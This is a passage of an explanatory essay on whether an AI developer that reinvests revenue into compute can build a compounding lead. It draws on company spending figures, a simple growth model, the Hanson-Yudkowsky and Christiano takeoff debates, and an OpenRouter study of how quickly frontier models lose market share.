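# Compounding reinvestment and the widening lead of a single AI developer

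## How AI earnings become computing power, and what it means to be ahead

Compounding reinvestment is the cycle in which an AI company spends its income on computing power, uses that power to build better models, earns more from those models and buys more computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, have grown very fast this way. Their combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by August, according to the research institute Epoch AI (2026). A company that completes the cycle faster than its competitors might pull steadily ahead. But competitors can copy its methods, raise outside funding and buy the same chips, and governments can intervene.

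"Compute" means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train, test and run AI models. A frontier developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The reinvestment loop is the cycle described above, with the addition that compute can raise revenue either by making models better or by letting more people use existing ones.

### Where a dollar of revenue goes

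Anthropic spent roughly $2.16 for every dollar customers paid it in 2025. About 60 cents went on inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Another 64 cents or so went on staff and other costs, and about 91 cents on compute for research and development (R&D), which means inventing, testing and training the models it would sell next. These amounts follow from a spending breakdown by Epoch AI, which also covers two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

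| | Anthropic, all of 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% of spending | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other costs | (included above) | 27% | 15% |

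The Chinese figures come from documents that both firms had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026. Anthropic's figures are less reliable because they rest on press reports of the company's "optimistic" projections in December 2025, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for Anthropic somewhat speculative.

R&D compute is the largest single expense for Anthropic, Z.ai and MiniMax, and the one that depends least on the number of customers. Each extra request adds to the inference bill, but the experiments behind a model cost the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Z.ai spent nearly $7 on R&D compute for every dollar of revenue, and MiniMax about $2.70. On an annual basis, Anthropic spent about eleven times as much as Z.ai on R&D compute but had more than eighty times the revenue. A big developer can therefore spend far more on research than a small one while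 using a smaller share of its revenue, and the idea of a self-reinforcing lead starts from this advantage.

Only a small part of spending on R&D compute goes into the models that customers use. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The share was about 12% for Z.ai and about 23% for MiniMax. The rest paid for smaller trial runs, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do. Still, most of the research budget goes toward learning what works, and that knowledge is harder to keep from competitors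 than a data centre is.

A developer also has to choose how to split its compute between serving customers, which brings in revenue now, and running experiments, which bring in nothing until a better model goes on sale. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

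For each dollar it earned in 2025, Anthropic spent that dollar and another $1.16, which came from outside capital, meaning money from investors, lenders or partners. Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai had no profit to keep and invest in these periods, so "reinvestment" is a slightly loose word for what they were doing. Revenue mattered partly as cash and partly as evidence to show investors. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt used to finance chips and data centres for Anthropic's use. These are part of a building programme that the company announced when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year.

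Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about 55 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, down from roughly two dollars a year earlier, based on totals in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

### Renting compute and owning it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies that own huge amounts of hardware. SpaceX, the parent of the developer SpaceXAI, runs its own data centres and rents part of their capacity to Anthropic and Google.

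A company that rents compute depends on other firms to supply it, and some of those firms are rivals. Google sells compute to Anthropic, competes with it, owns part of it and buys its models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders such suppliers might put their own compute needs first. Anthropic's spending on Google's chips may speed up Anthropic's next model, but it also adds to a competitor's revenue.

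Rented compute also costs significantly more at short notice than under multi-year contracts, and Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of short-notice compute for much of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can avoid that premium by signing early, and by then Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, pointed out that many of the company's customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, while much of the compute bill falls due regardless. In practice, the reinvestment loop therefore depends on forecasts. A developer commits to compute based on the revenue it expects, and a wrong forecast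 can leave it short of chips or paying for chips that nobody is using.

These arrangements make it hard to say how much compute a developer has. Google's fleet also serves outside cloud customers and Google's other products, so only part of it counts towards DeepMind. Amazon, Google and Microsoft host OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their clouds and share the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats it as debatable whether that capacity belongs in the developer's total, since the developer may not be able to switch those chips from serving customers to research.

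### Three ways to measure a lead

From here on, "the leader" means whichever developer is ahead at the time, and "a follower" means any developer that is behind. "Ahead" can mean several things.

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that serves as a common unit), Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's ratio to Anthropic was therefore about 1.5, and its ratio to SpaceXAI about 2.8. OpenAI may not have been ahead of DeepMind, because the plausible range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The ratio to Anthropic has probably fallen since, if spending is a guide, because Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold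 a year and OpenAI's threefold.

The capability gap is how much better the leader's models are than the follower's at a given moment. The time lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The two are easy to confuse, and they can behave quite differently. Suppose we measure capability by the length of task a model can complete, the leader's figure doubles every year, and the follower repeats everything the leader did exactly one year later.

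| Year | Leader | Follower | Capability gap | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 year |
| 2 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 1 year |
| 3 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 1 year |
| 4 | 16 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | 1 year |

The gap grows eightfold, but the follower stays the same number of days behind throughout. The lead therefore seems to widen when judged by the size of the gap, but not when judged by time. It also stays constant when measured in doublings instead of hours, since the leader is exactly one doubling ahead in every row.

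A compute ratio can also be expressed as a lead in time, which is shorter when compute grows faster. If the leader's compute has been growing by a factor *g* each year and is now *R* times the follower's, then the leader had the follower's present amount ln *R* / ln *g* years ago. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so a ratio of 1.5 puts it about three months ahead of Anthropic in compute at the end of the year, assuming steady growth. If compute grew by half each year, the same ratio would be a one-year lead.

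That lead is in compute, however, which is only an input. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and nearly caught up with it in revenue during 2026. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, provide a more extreme case. In October 2026 the best of them on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities was GLM-5.3, which matched the level the best closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. It was made by Z.ai, which had $27 million of revenue in the first half of 2025. Cyber skills are only one domain, and Z.ai's finances may look very different by now. Even so, it is hard to explain how a developer so much smaller could be only months behind if each company has to discover everything for itself.

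Part of the explanation may be diffusion, the spread of methods and capabilities from the leader to others. Denain and Wu list several routes. Researchers publish, and rumours spread. A follower can study a released model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it. It can also train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Or it may simply learn that something is possible and stop spending money on the alternatives.

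### When a lead would be decisive

The value of a time lead depends on how much AI improves during that time. A six-month lead is a modest commercial advantage if models improve slowly. It could matter much more during a takeoff, the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, because the leader might pass through most of that range before the follower had entered it. In the example above, the time lead would stay the same while the capability gap became enormous.

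The most extreme lead would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority great enough to allow complete world domination. A company that sold most of the world's AI and made more profit than any firm in history would still lack this advantage as long as governments could tax it, regulate it or seize its data centres. A related term, unipolar outcome, describes a world in which one actor has more power than all the others combined could resist. That actor could be a company, or a state that took control of the leading developer.

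People disagree about whether a developer that turns money into compute faster than its rivals gains a self-reinforcing lead that could become decisive, or whether imitation, outside investors, chip suppliers and governments erode that lead. Those who think the lead compounds argue that better models bring in more revenue and speed up research on the next ones, so a small early advantage keeps growing. Those who expect it to erode reply that followers learn from the leader at a fraction of its cost, and that investors and chip suppliers will back anyone with a credible chance of catching up. A third view is that a few large developers stay roughly level with one another because only they can afford the enormous cost of building frontier models.

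## The case that a lead compounds

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, described the company's growth as a reinvestment loop and wrote that "the cycle compounds." As evidence, she compared OpenAI's compute, measured by the electrical power it draws, with the company's annual revenue rate.

| Year | Compute | Annual revenue rate | Revenue per gigawatt |
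|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 gigawatts | over $20 billion | a little over $10 billion |

Friar believes that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute. That is plausible, but three pairs of figures can't show it. OpenAI orders compute based on the revenue it expects, so compute and revenue would tend to rise together even if sales were growing for some other reason, such as better training methods.

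A loop that makes one company grow doesn't by itself widen its lead, because its rivals have loops of their own. If OpenAI and Anthropic both triple their compute every year, the ratio between them stays the same. In *The Work Now Within Reach* (2026), Friar made the stronger claim that OpenAI's advantages in research, products and compute build on one another and will let it lead through successive generations of AI. As the company's finance chief, she has obvious reasons to say this, but people outside OpenAI have made similar arguments.

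### Copying a new method at greater scale

*Capital and Industry*, posted on the forum LessWrong in the summer of 2025 by the writer of the newsletter East Wind, argued that it was already too late for a new company to join the race. Strong models bring in customers, customers attract investors, and the investors' money buys the chips and researchers that keep the models strong. The price of entry also keeps rising. Two new start-ups, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, had each raised about $2 billion within a year, and the writer doubted that this would be enough.

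The essay seems to have been wrong to predict that a shortage of capital would condemn Chinese start-ups such as Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to "premature irrelevance". Z.ai went on to make GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that was months behind the best closed models in cyber skills.

A reader argued in a comment below the essay that a small company is unlikely to win by inventing a better method, and this is probably the most important argument on this side. A method that gets more out of a little compute will usually get more out of a lot of compute too, so it is worth most to whoever has the most chips. The inventor can't catch up quickly, because a one-gigawatt data-centre campus costs about $45 billion and, even with a national government's budget, takes one to two years to build. By the time it opens, the larger companies will have rebuilt the method and run it at their own scale.

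The commenter's example was the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI introduced the technique with its o1 model in 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, and all the main developers soon adopted it. The commenter expected the barrier to keep rising as individual companies moved to campuses of roughly five gigawatts, which would cost about $200 billion each.

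This works well against a newcomer with a clever idea and few chips, but less well for the leading company against the one in second place, which also has plenty of chips and can also copy. Even DeepSeek, which had far less compute than OpenAI, was among the companies that quickly picked up the new technique.

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, made a more recent version of the case to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (2026). He put the basic cost of compute at $10–15 million per megawatt and said Anthropic's revenue had gone as high as $50 million per megawatt. A developer in that position can spend $10 on serving customers, take in $50 and put the difference into training. Friar's figures imply that OpenAI's revenue was only about $10 million per megawatt up to 2025, which would barely have covered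 the compute at those prices. If both sets of figures are roughly right, the loop became much more powerful in 2026, because revenue could pay for expansion that had previously depended on investors.

Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be taking half of the world's new compute by the end of 2027. "Every force is screeching towards centralization," he said. His forecast has both companies pulling away from everyone else, but it leaves open whether either will pull away from the other.

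### When the loop widens a lead

A simple growth equation helps to show what would have to be true for one developer to pull away:

dK/dt = a·s·K^β − d·K

K is a developer's compute, and K^β is the revenue it brings in. The developer spends a share s of its revenue on more compute, and each unit spent buys an amount a of compute. Each year it loses a fraction d of its compute as chips wear out or become obsolete. The exponent β represents returns to scale, or how revenue changes as compute grows. Doubling compute multiplies revenue by about 1.4 if β = 0.5, by exactly 2 if β = 1, and by about 2.14 if β = 1.1. The values of a and β are illustrations, not estimates.

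Dividing by K gives the developer's growth rate:

growth rate = a·s·K^(β−1) − d

If β is 1, K drops out and a developer's size has no effect on how fast it grows. Two developers that reinvest the same share then stay in the same proportion for ever, and a company that starts with twice its rival's compute will always have twice as much. If the leader reinvests a share s₁ and the follower a smaller share s₂, the compute ratio R grows exponentially from its starting value R₀:

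R(t) = R₀ · e^(a·(s₁ − s₂)·t)

Depreciation cancels out because both developers lose compute at the same rate. Under the same formula, a follower that reinvests more than the leader will eventually overtake it, however far behind it starts.

With β below 1, growth slows as a developer gets bigger. Eventually its purchases only replace the chips it loses, and its compute settles at (a·s/d)^(1/(1−β)). This level doesn't depend on how much compute the developer started with, so initial leads vanish. A difference in reinvestment leaves a permanent gap, but the gap is bounded.

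With β above 1, the larger developer grows faster even when both reinvest the same share. The solution is hyperbolic, so compute reaches infinity at a definite date. A real developer would run short of customers, chips or electricity first, and the equation would stop applying. The equation also implies that a developer below a certain size shrinks, because its purchases don't cover depreciation. A small entrant might then need outside capital just to stay the same size.

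### A worked example

Suppose two developers start with one unit of compute each, with a = 1.5 and d = 0.2. The leader reinvests 80% of its revenue and the follower 60%. The ratio between their compute then changes as follows.

| Years | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 10 | 1.68 | 20 | no finite answer |

With β = 1, the leader has 148 units of compute after five years and the follower has 33. The leader reached 33 units a year and a half earlier, and this time lead grows by about three and a half months every year. In the earlier example of task lengths, only the capability gap grew.

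With β = 0.5, the leader's compute levels off at 36 units and the follower's at about 20, so the ratio never exceeds about 1.8. With β = 1.1, the leader's compute becomes infinite after about nine years, which is why the last cell has no number. Even the small increase in β from 1 to 1.1 quadruples the ratio at year five. Two people who agree on nearly everything about the AI business could therefore still disagree about whether one company will pull far ahead.

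A head start has a different effect from a higher reinvestment rate. Suppose both developers reinvest 80%, but the leader begins with twice the follower's compute. After five years, the leader has about 1.2 times the follower's compute if β = 0.5, still twice as much if β = 1, and about 5.5 times as much if β = 1.1.

If β is high enough, a head start can make up for reinvesting less. The leader grows faster than the follower whenever R^(β−1) is greater than s₂/s₁. If the leader reinvests 60% and the follower 80%, the leader needs about 1.8 times the follower's compute to keep extending its lead when β = 1.5, and about 18 times the follower's compute when β = 1.1. When people talk about a runaway winner, they usually mean a lead that keeps growing even if the leader reinvests a smaller share, and this requires a β above 1.

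### What could act like a higher β

In the equation, each developer's revenue depends only on its own compute. But customers compare products, and many will switch to a model that is only slightly better, so a small technical advantage can bring a large commercial one.

Suppose two developers compete for $100 billion of annual revenue and split it in proportion to the square of their compute. With equal compute, each gets $50 billion. If one has 1.5 times as much compute as the other, the leader gets $69 billion and the follower $31 billion. The leader then earns about $46 billion per unit of compute against the follower's $31 billion, so it grows faster even if both reinvest the same share of revenue. The effect is much like that of a β above 1, although it fades once the leader has most of the market, because few customers are left to win.

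Some evidence suggests that relative quality matters this much. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow for the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slow growth largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with OpenAI's, but also mentions customers' worries about data retention and a possible seasonal dip.

But the company with the best model isn't always the one with the most compute. Josh You and Lynette Bye, who write for Epoch AI's newsletter, reported in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) that Anthropic's annual revenue rate grew from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025 and reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. OpenAI's was a little over $40 billion in August. Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI despite starting the year with less compute. In the equation, a smaller developer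 can overtake a larger one only if it reinvests more or gets more revenue and new compute out of what it has. Customers' preference for the best model therefore strengthens a compute lead only if compute reliably produces the best model.

Fixed research costs also favour larger developers, as the comparison between Anthropic and Z.ai showed. Dwarkesh Patel made the same point in the interview and added that when compute is scarce, a developer that is slightly ahead can charge a much higher markup because it gets more value from each chip.

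Data from users could help the leader too. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, and Friar wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that seeing where they find value and where they run into trouble helps shape the company's research. A developer with few users learns less from them. Friar didn't say how much this feedback had improved OpenAI's models, so the size of this advantage is unclear. The effect would be much larger if future models could learn continuously from the work they do for customers, since the most widely used model would then have the most work to learn from.

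Customers learn as well. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) presents a two-period formal model in which a business builds a product on an established developer's model and a rival developer arrives in the second period. By then the business has learnt how to test, adjust and integrate the first developer's models, so it can adapt later models from the same family more cheaply. The rival has to offer something good enough to outweigh that saving, even if the first developer never trains on its customers' data. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, made a similar point about companies that have fitted their data, security procedures and staff training to one supplier.

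OpenAI's own figures suggest that habits form among individuals, too. People on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, according to Friar. We don't know whether they would have done the same with a competitor's product.

Talented researchers may also prefer to join the leader. They need compute for their experiments, and shares in a company that is pulling ahead are an attractive form of pay. If the best people join the leader, its compute becomes more productive and attracts still more of them. But researchers can also leave for more money. *Capital and Industry* says the loop had been challenged only by the willingness of large technology companies to spend billions on hiring researchers away from AI developers. Meta, which wasn't the leader, was offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars.

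AI systems that do research could also speed up the loop. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share-sale filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't develop such systems.

### What the view needs

For a lead to keep compounding, revenue has to keep rising at least in proportion to compute, which can't continue indefinitely. You and Bye calculated that if the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years, though they didn't offer this as a forecast. Growth might continue for some time if each improvement in AI opens up a new kind of work, as coding agents seem to have done around the end of 2025. If customers instead decide existing models are good enough, β falls and leads start to shrink. The outcome then depends largely on how far ahead the leader is at that point.

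The leader also has to keep reinvesting as much as its rivals do. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to do so, because he thinks their boards would rather build more advanced AI than pay dividends. If he is wrong about one of them, the lead could disappear quickly. With the numbers in the worked example and β = 1, a follower that starts with half the leader's compute but reinvests 80% while the leader reinvests 60% catches up in a little over two years. It could catch up sooner if investors funded it to spend more than it earns.

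A third condition is that the leader can keep buying compute at a reasonable price. In the equation, a is constant, but a developer that grows faster than it planned has to buy compute at short notice. Rijo reported that such purchases helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into a loss of $567 million in the third. Suppliers can also raise their prices when they see how much a developer earns from their chips. Rushed purchases and higher prices would both lower a for the leader, possibly by more than for a follower that is growing slowly and can wait.

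A developer that buys too far ahead has the opposite problem. In the equation, a company whose revenue disappoints buys less the next year, but a real company is bound by commitments of the kind Kahn described. The argument that a lead compounds therefore depends on the leader forecasting well several years in a row, and a bad forecast does more harm the larger the leader's commitments are.

The leader also has to be able to sell its best models. When the two Patels spoke in August 2026, OpenAI had not yet released its Astra model, and Dylan Patel argued that safety concerns and regulation were slowing the leading American companies more than the Chinese developers of open-weight models. A developer that holds back its best model gives its rivals a chance to catch up in revenue. Dwarkesh Patel worried instead that a developer might keep using a withheld model to build the next one, extending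 its lead without outsiders being able to see it.

The hardest condition in the equation to satisfy is that a follower gains nothing from the leader's discoveries. In reality, it gains a good deal. The argument about small inventors depends on large companies being able to quickly reproduce other people's methods, so anyone who makes it can't also assume that the leader's own methods will stay secret for long. The most consistent version of the case accepts that methods spread and bases the lead on compute, which rivals have to build or rent for themselves. For the lead to last, extra compute has to keep producing a difference that customers will pay for, even when everyone knows how the best models work.

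## The case that a lead erodes

A company can widen its lead only if its rivals don't get the same improvements. People who expect leads to erode think most of the progress behind any product comes from outside the company that sells it, and that the company's own discoveries don't stay private for long.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which the two argued about this in 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading the business plan of a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each generation of tools to build the next, and sell very little until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

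The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team had a long head start in the most powerful technology of the century, but it never came close to dominance, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

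Unlike UberTool, OpenAI and Anthropic sell what they make. Sales pay for the next round of improvement, but they also give everyone who wants to copy the product access to it.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best firm gets ahead of the rest. The gap tends to be smaller when information leaks, when firms own shares in each other, and when they buy from one another, because some of the winner's gains then go to the rivals that supply it. The gap tends to be larger when past wins help a firm win again, when firms put more resources into the contest, and when customers are very sensitive to quality. Both kinds of condition are common in today's AI industry. For example, Google sells chips to Anthropic and owns part of it, but the leading developers are also spending enormous sums to beat each other.

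Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, broadly accepted the list but put most weight on how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself further. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. Hanson replied that he couldn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools.

### Gradual progress and many projects

Hanson expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which makes some of his reasoning look dated. The AI researcher Paul Christiano later revised Hanson's arguments and added new ones. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which will already transform the world. He expected the world economy to double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. On this view, no single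 step puts the leader far ahead of everyone else, because its rivals already have something nearly as good.

Christiano's argument is mainly about how sudden the arrival of powerful AI will be, so it needs another step before we can draw a conclusion about who will own it. Kokotajlo (2019) described that step, though he disagreed with the conclusion. One project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined, and innovations spread through trade and theft. If a project did get ahead, others that were only slightly less powerful could form a coalition to counterbalance it.

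The argument that a lead erodes depends heavily on how much of the world's progress comes from the leader. Suppose a developer makes a fifth of all useful discoveries, keeps them secret and learns everything its rivals discover. It can then draw on 100% of the world's discoveries and its rivals on 80%, an advantage of only 1.25 to 1. If it makes half of all discoveries, the advantage is 2 to 1. The argument is therefore weaker if OpenAI and Anthropic together take half of all new compute, as Dylan Patel forecasts.

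Yudkowsky's main objection, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), was that having 95% of the technology doesn't guarantee even 10% of the impact. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. He also cited AlphaGo, a Go program that contained little new technology but was far stronger than the trend in Go programs would have suggested, and chimpanzees, which have most of what human brains have but don't have a tenth of our technology. Christiano had argued that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, whereas AI developers aim for usefulness, and people usually make gradual progress on what they aim for. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still shows that a small change in design can produce a very large jump in general ability.

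Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. The growth of AI revenue since then slightly favours his view that a slower takeoff is more likely. Imperfect systems have turned out to be worth a lot of money, while Yudkowsky expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back much of their effect. But this can't rule out a later jump.

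### How quickly a model loses its share

Hanson in 2008 and Christiano in 2018 wrote before there was much of a market to study. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses nearly three years of sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from almost every major developer. Customers there pay the developer's list price plus a small fee, and they can switch models by changing one piece of text in their software.

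The researchers reconstructed weekly sales from 437 archived copies of OpenRouter's public rankings and added data from the company for the most recent weeks. They matched the sales to prices and test scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation. The resulting dataset contains repeated observations of 358 model versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026.

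A version is one fixed set of trained parameters. It answers questions as well today as it did when it was released, so it loses value almost entirely because something better arrives. Sales usually climb for a few weeks while customers try a new version, so the study measures decline from the fourth week. The study counts a version as "frontier" if it was in the top tenth of available versions for capability when it was released.

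The median frontier version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks and three-quarters within twenty. After a year it had about 4% of its original share left. OpenAI's GPT-4o, for instance, rose to 18% of revenue on OpenRouter but had less than 1% a year after launch.

To explain the speed, Zhang and colleagues used a standard model of how customers choose between products. In simplified form, the share of version *i* depends on its capability k and its price p:

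share of *i* ∝ e^(θ·k) / p^λ

The number θ measures how much customers care about capability, and λ measures how much they care about price. Capability is measured in standard deviations, which describe how spread out the versions' test scores are. The estimate of θ was 2.74, so a version one standard deviation better than another at the same price gets about fifteen times the sales. The estimate of λ was only 0.69, but it is less reliable because developers rarely change their prices and better versions tend to cost more.

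If a version stays the same while its competitors' capability grows by g standard deviations a year, the model predicts that its share will fall at this rate:

decay rate = θ · (1 − s) · g

Here s is the version's current share. When θ is 2.74, g is about 1 and s is small, the share falls by roughly 2.7 log points a year. A fall of x log points multiplies the share by e^(−x), so the version loses about 94% of its share in a year. The study's central estimate of the actual decline is 3.2 log points, or 96%.

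The researchers also tested the formula on each of twelve kinds of use. They estimated θ for each use from the versions customers chose, predicted how fast shares would decline, and compared the predictions with the actual declines. The table gives six of the twelve, with half-lives calculated from their weekly rates. The half-life is the time it takes a frontier version to lose half its share of that use. Tokens are the small pieces of text developers use to measure and bill usage.

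| Use | Share of tokens | Actual half-life | Predicted half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 51% | 9 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Science | 10% | 15 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Role-play | 10% | 29 weeks | 18 weeks |
| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Translation | 0.9% | no decline | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 63 weeks |

The formula is about right on average and correctly identifies programming as the use where versions lose share fastest. It fails completely for translation, perhaps because customers were still adopting new versions for most of the first year.

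These results support the view that a lead erodes, but they also support the opposing view. Customers leave an old model for a better one within months, so a leader that always had the best programming model would gain from their sensitivity to quality.

### Who takes the share

The decline in an incumbent's share is hard to attribute to rivals. Its share falls by about 23% on average from the four weeks before a comparable rival model's release to the four weeks after. But it also falls by about 21% in the rare four-week periods with no comparable release close by. Releases are so frequent that customers are nearly always moving to something new.

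Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at which versions gained share. They assumed that the appeal of versions at least 26 weeks old stays constant as long as their prices don't change. If the combined share of these old versions falls, something else must have become more attractive, and the sales data show what customers bought instead. By this method, newer versions from other developers took 84% of the average first-year loss, and the developer's own newer versions took 14%. Older models whose prices were cut took almost none of it.

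The estimate of roughly four-fifths is uncertain because it comes from only 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year. It falls to about two-thirds under a different definition of "frontier", and to 53% when only versions at least a year old are used as the fixed point. If customers tend to stay with the same developer when they upgrade, about a third of the loss goes to that developer's own newer versions, though a larger share still goes to rivals.

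The average frontier model did not lose most of its share to its developer's newer models, as we would expect if one developer were pulling far ahead of its rivals. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have been an exception for a time. It had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025 and lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release. Rivals released comparable models in the same weeks, so we can't attribute the whole fall to Anthropic's new model.

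"Rivals" also means any other developer, including the largest. If OpenAI and Anthropic kept overtaking each other and nobody else ever caught up, old versions would still lose most of their share to rivals. The study is much better evidence against a permanent lead for one model than it is evidence that small companies can catch up with big ones.

### What the developer keeps

A developer keeps its data, methods, infrastructure and partly trained models from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues treat these as a separate asset from the version on sale. To estimate how quickly this asset loses value, they looked at cases where a developer's own release had put it ahead of the other leading developers. Its lead in capability then shrank by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, compared with 3.2 for the revenue share of a single version. At these rates, a version loses half its share in under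 three months, while a developer loses half its lead in 12 to 17 months.

The extra revenue a developer gained from getting ahead lasted even longer, with no measurable decline within a year. So customers may abandon each model quickly but keep paying the company that made it. This is the most important qualification to the study's main result, and it means that a leader that regularly releases good models could well stay ahead.

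Staying ahead is expensive, though. The study estimates that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on versions replaces capability that competitors have made obsolete. The rest, 14% to 24%, adds to the total value of their models. More of the spending has lasting value if much of the research budget builds methods and data that carry over to later models, but no developer publishes that split. Denain and Wu found that final training runs are only a small part of R&D compute spending, so the lasting part could be large. But many of the other experiments may have been useful for only one model.

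Rapid obsolescence hurts followers too. To pay for itself, a version must reach annualized revenue of about three times its development cost within a month of launch, assuming a gross margin of 60% and a market growing as fast as the large developers' revenue. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need about $3 billion a year. OpenAI or Anthropic might earn this from existing customers, but a new company would have to win nearly all of its customers from competitors.

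The customers in the study are also unusually willing to switch models. Many use OpenRouter because it makes switching easy, and coding agents account for much of the traffic. The study doesn't cover large companies with negotiated contracts or people using a developer's own products, such as ChatGPT. The researchers expect old versions to lose traffic more slowly in large companies than on OpenRouter, because these companies have to check a new model before relying on it. They expect the decline to be at least as fast in consumer products, where the developer usually changes the default model on release day. But that decline doesn't mean the developer is losing customers, since OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's users when it moves them to a new model.

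A falling market share doesn't necessarily mean falling revenue. Total spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among frontier versions still on sale at the end of that year, the median version's share of revenue had fallen by more than 90%, but its revenue in dollars was only 8% lower. However, OpenRouter grew faster than the big developers' revenue. If the market had grown only as fast as their revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%. A leader could lose a lot of market share and still have more money to reinvest each year, although the budgets of rivals gaining share would grow faster.

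### Cheaper training helps both sides

Followers can match the leader's past models for less than the leader spent on them. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The cost fell because chips provided more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, described the relationship with a simple formula:

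p = f_a(f_h(i))

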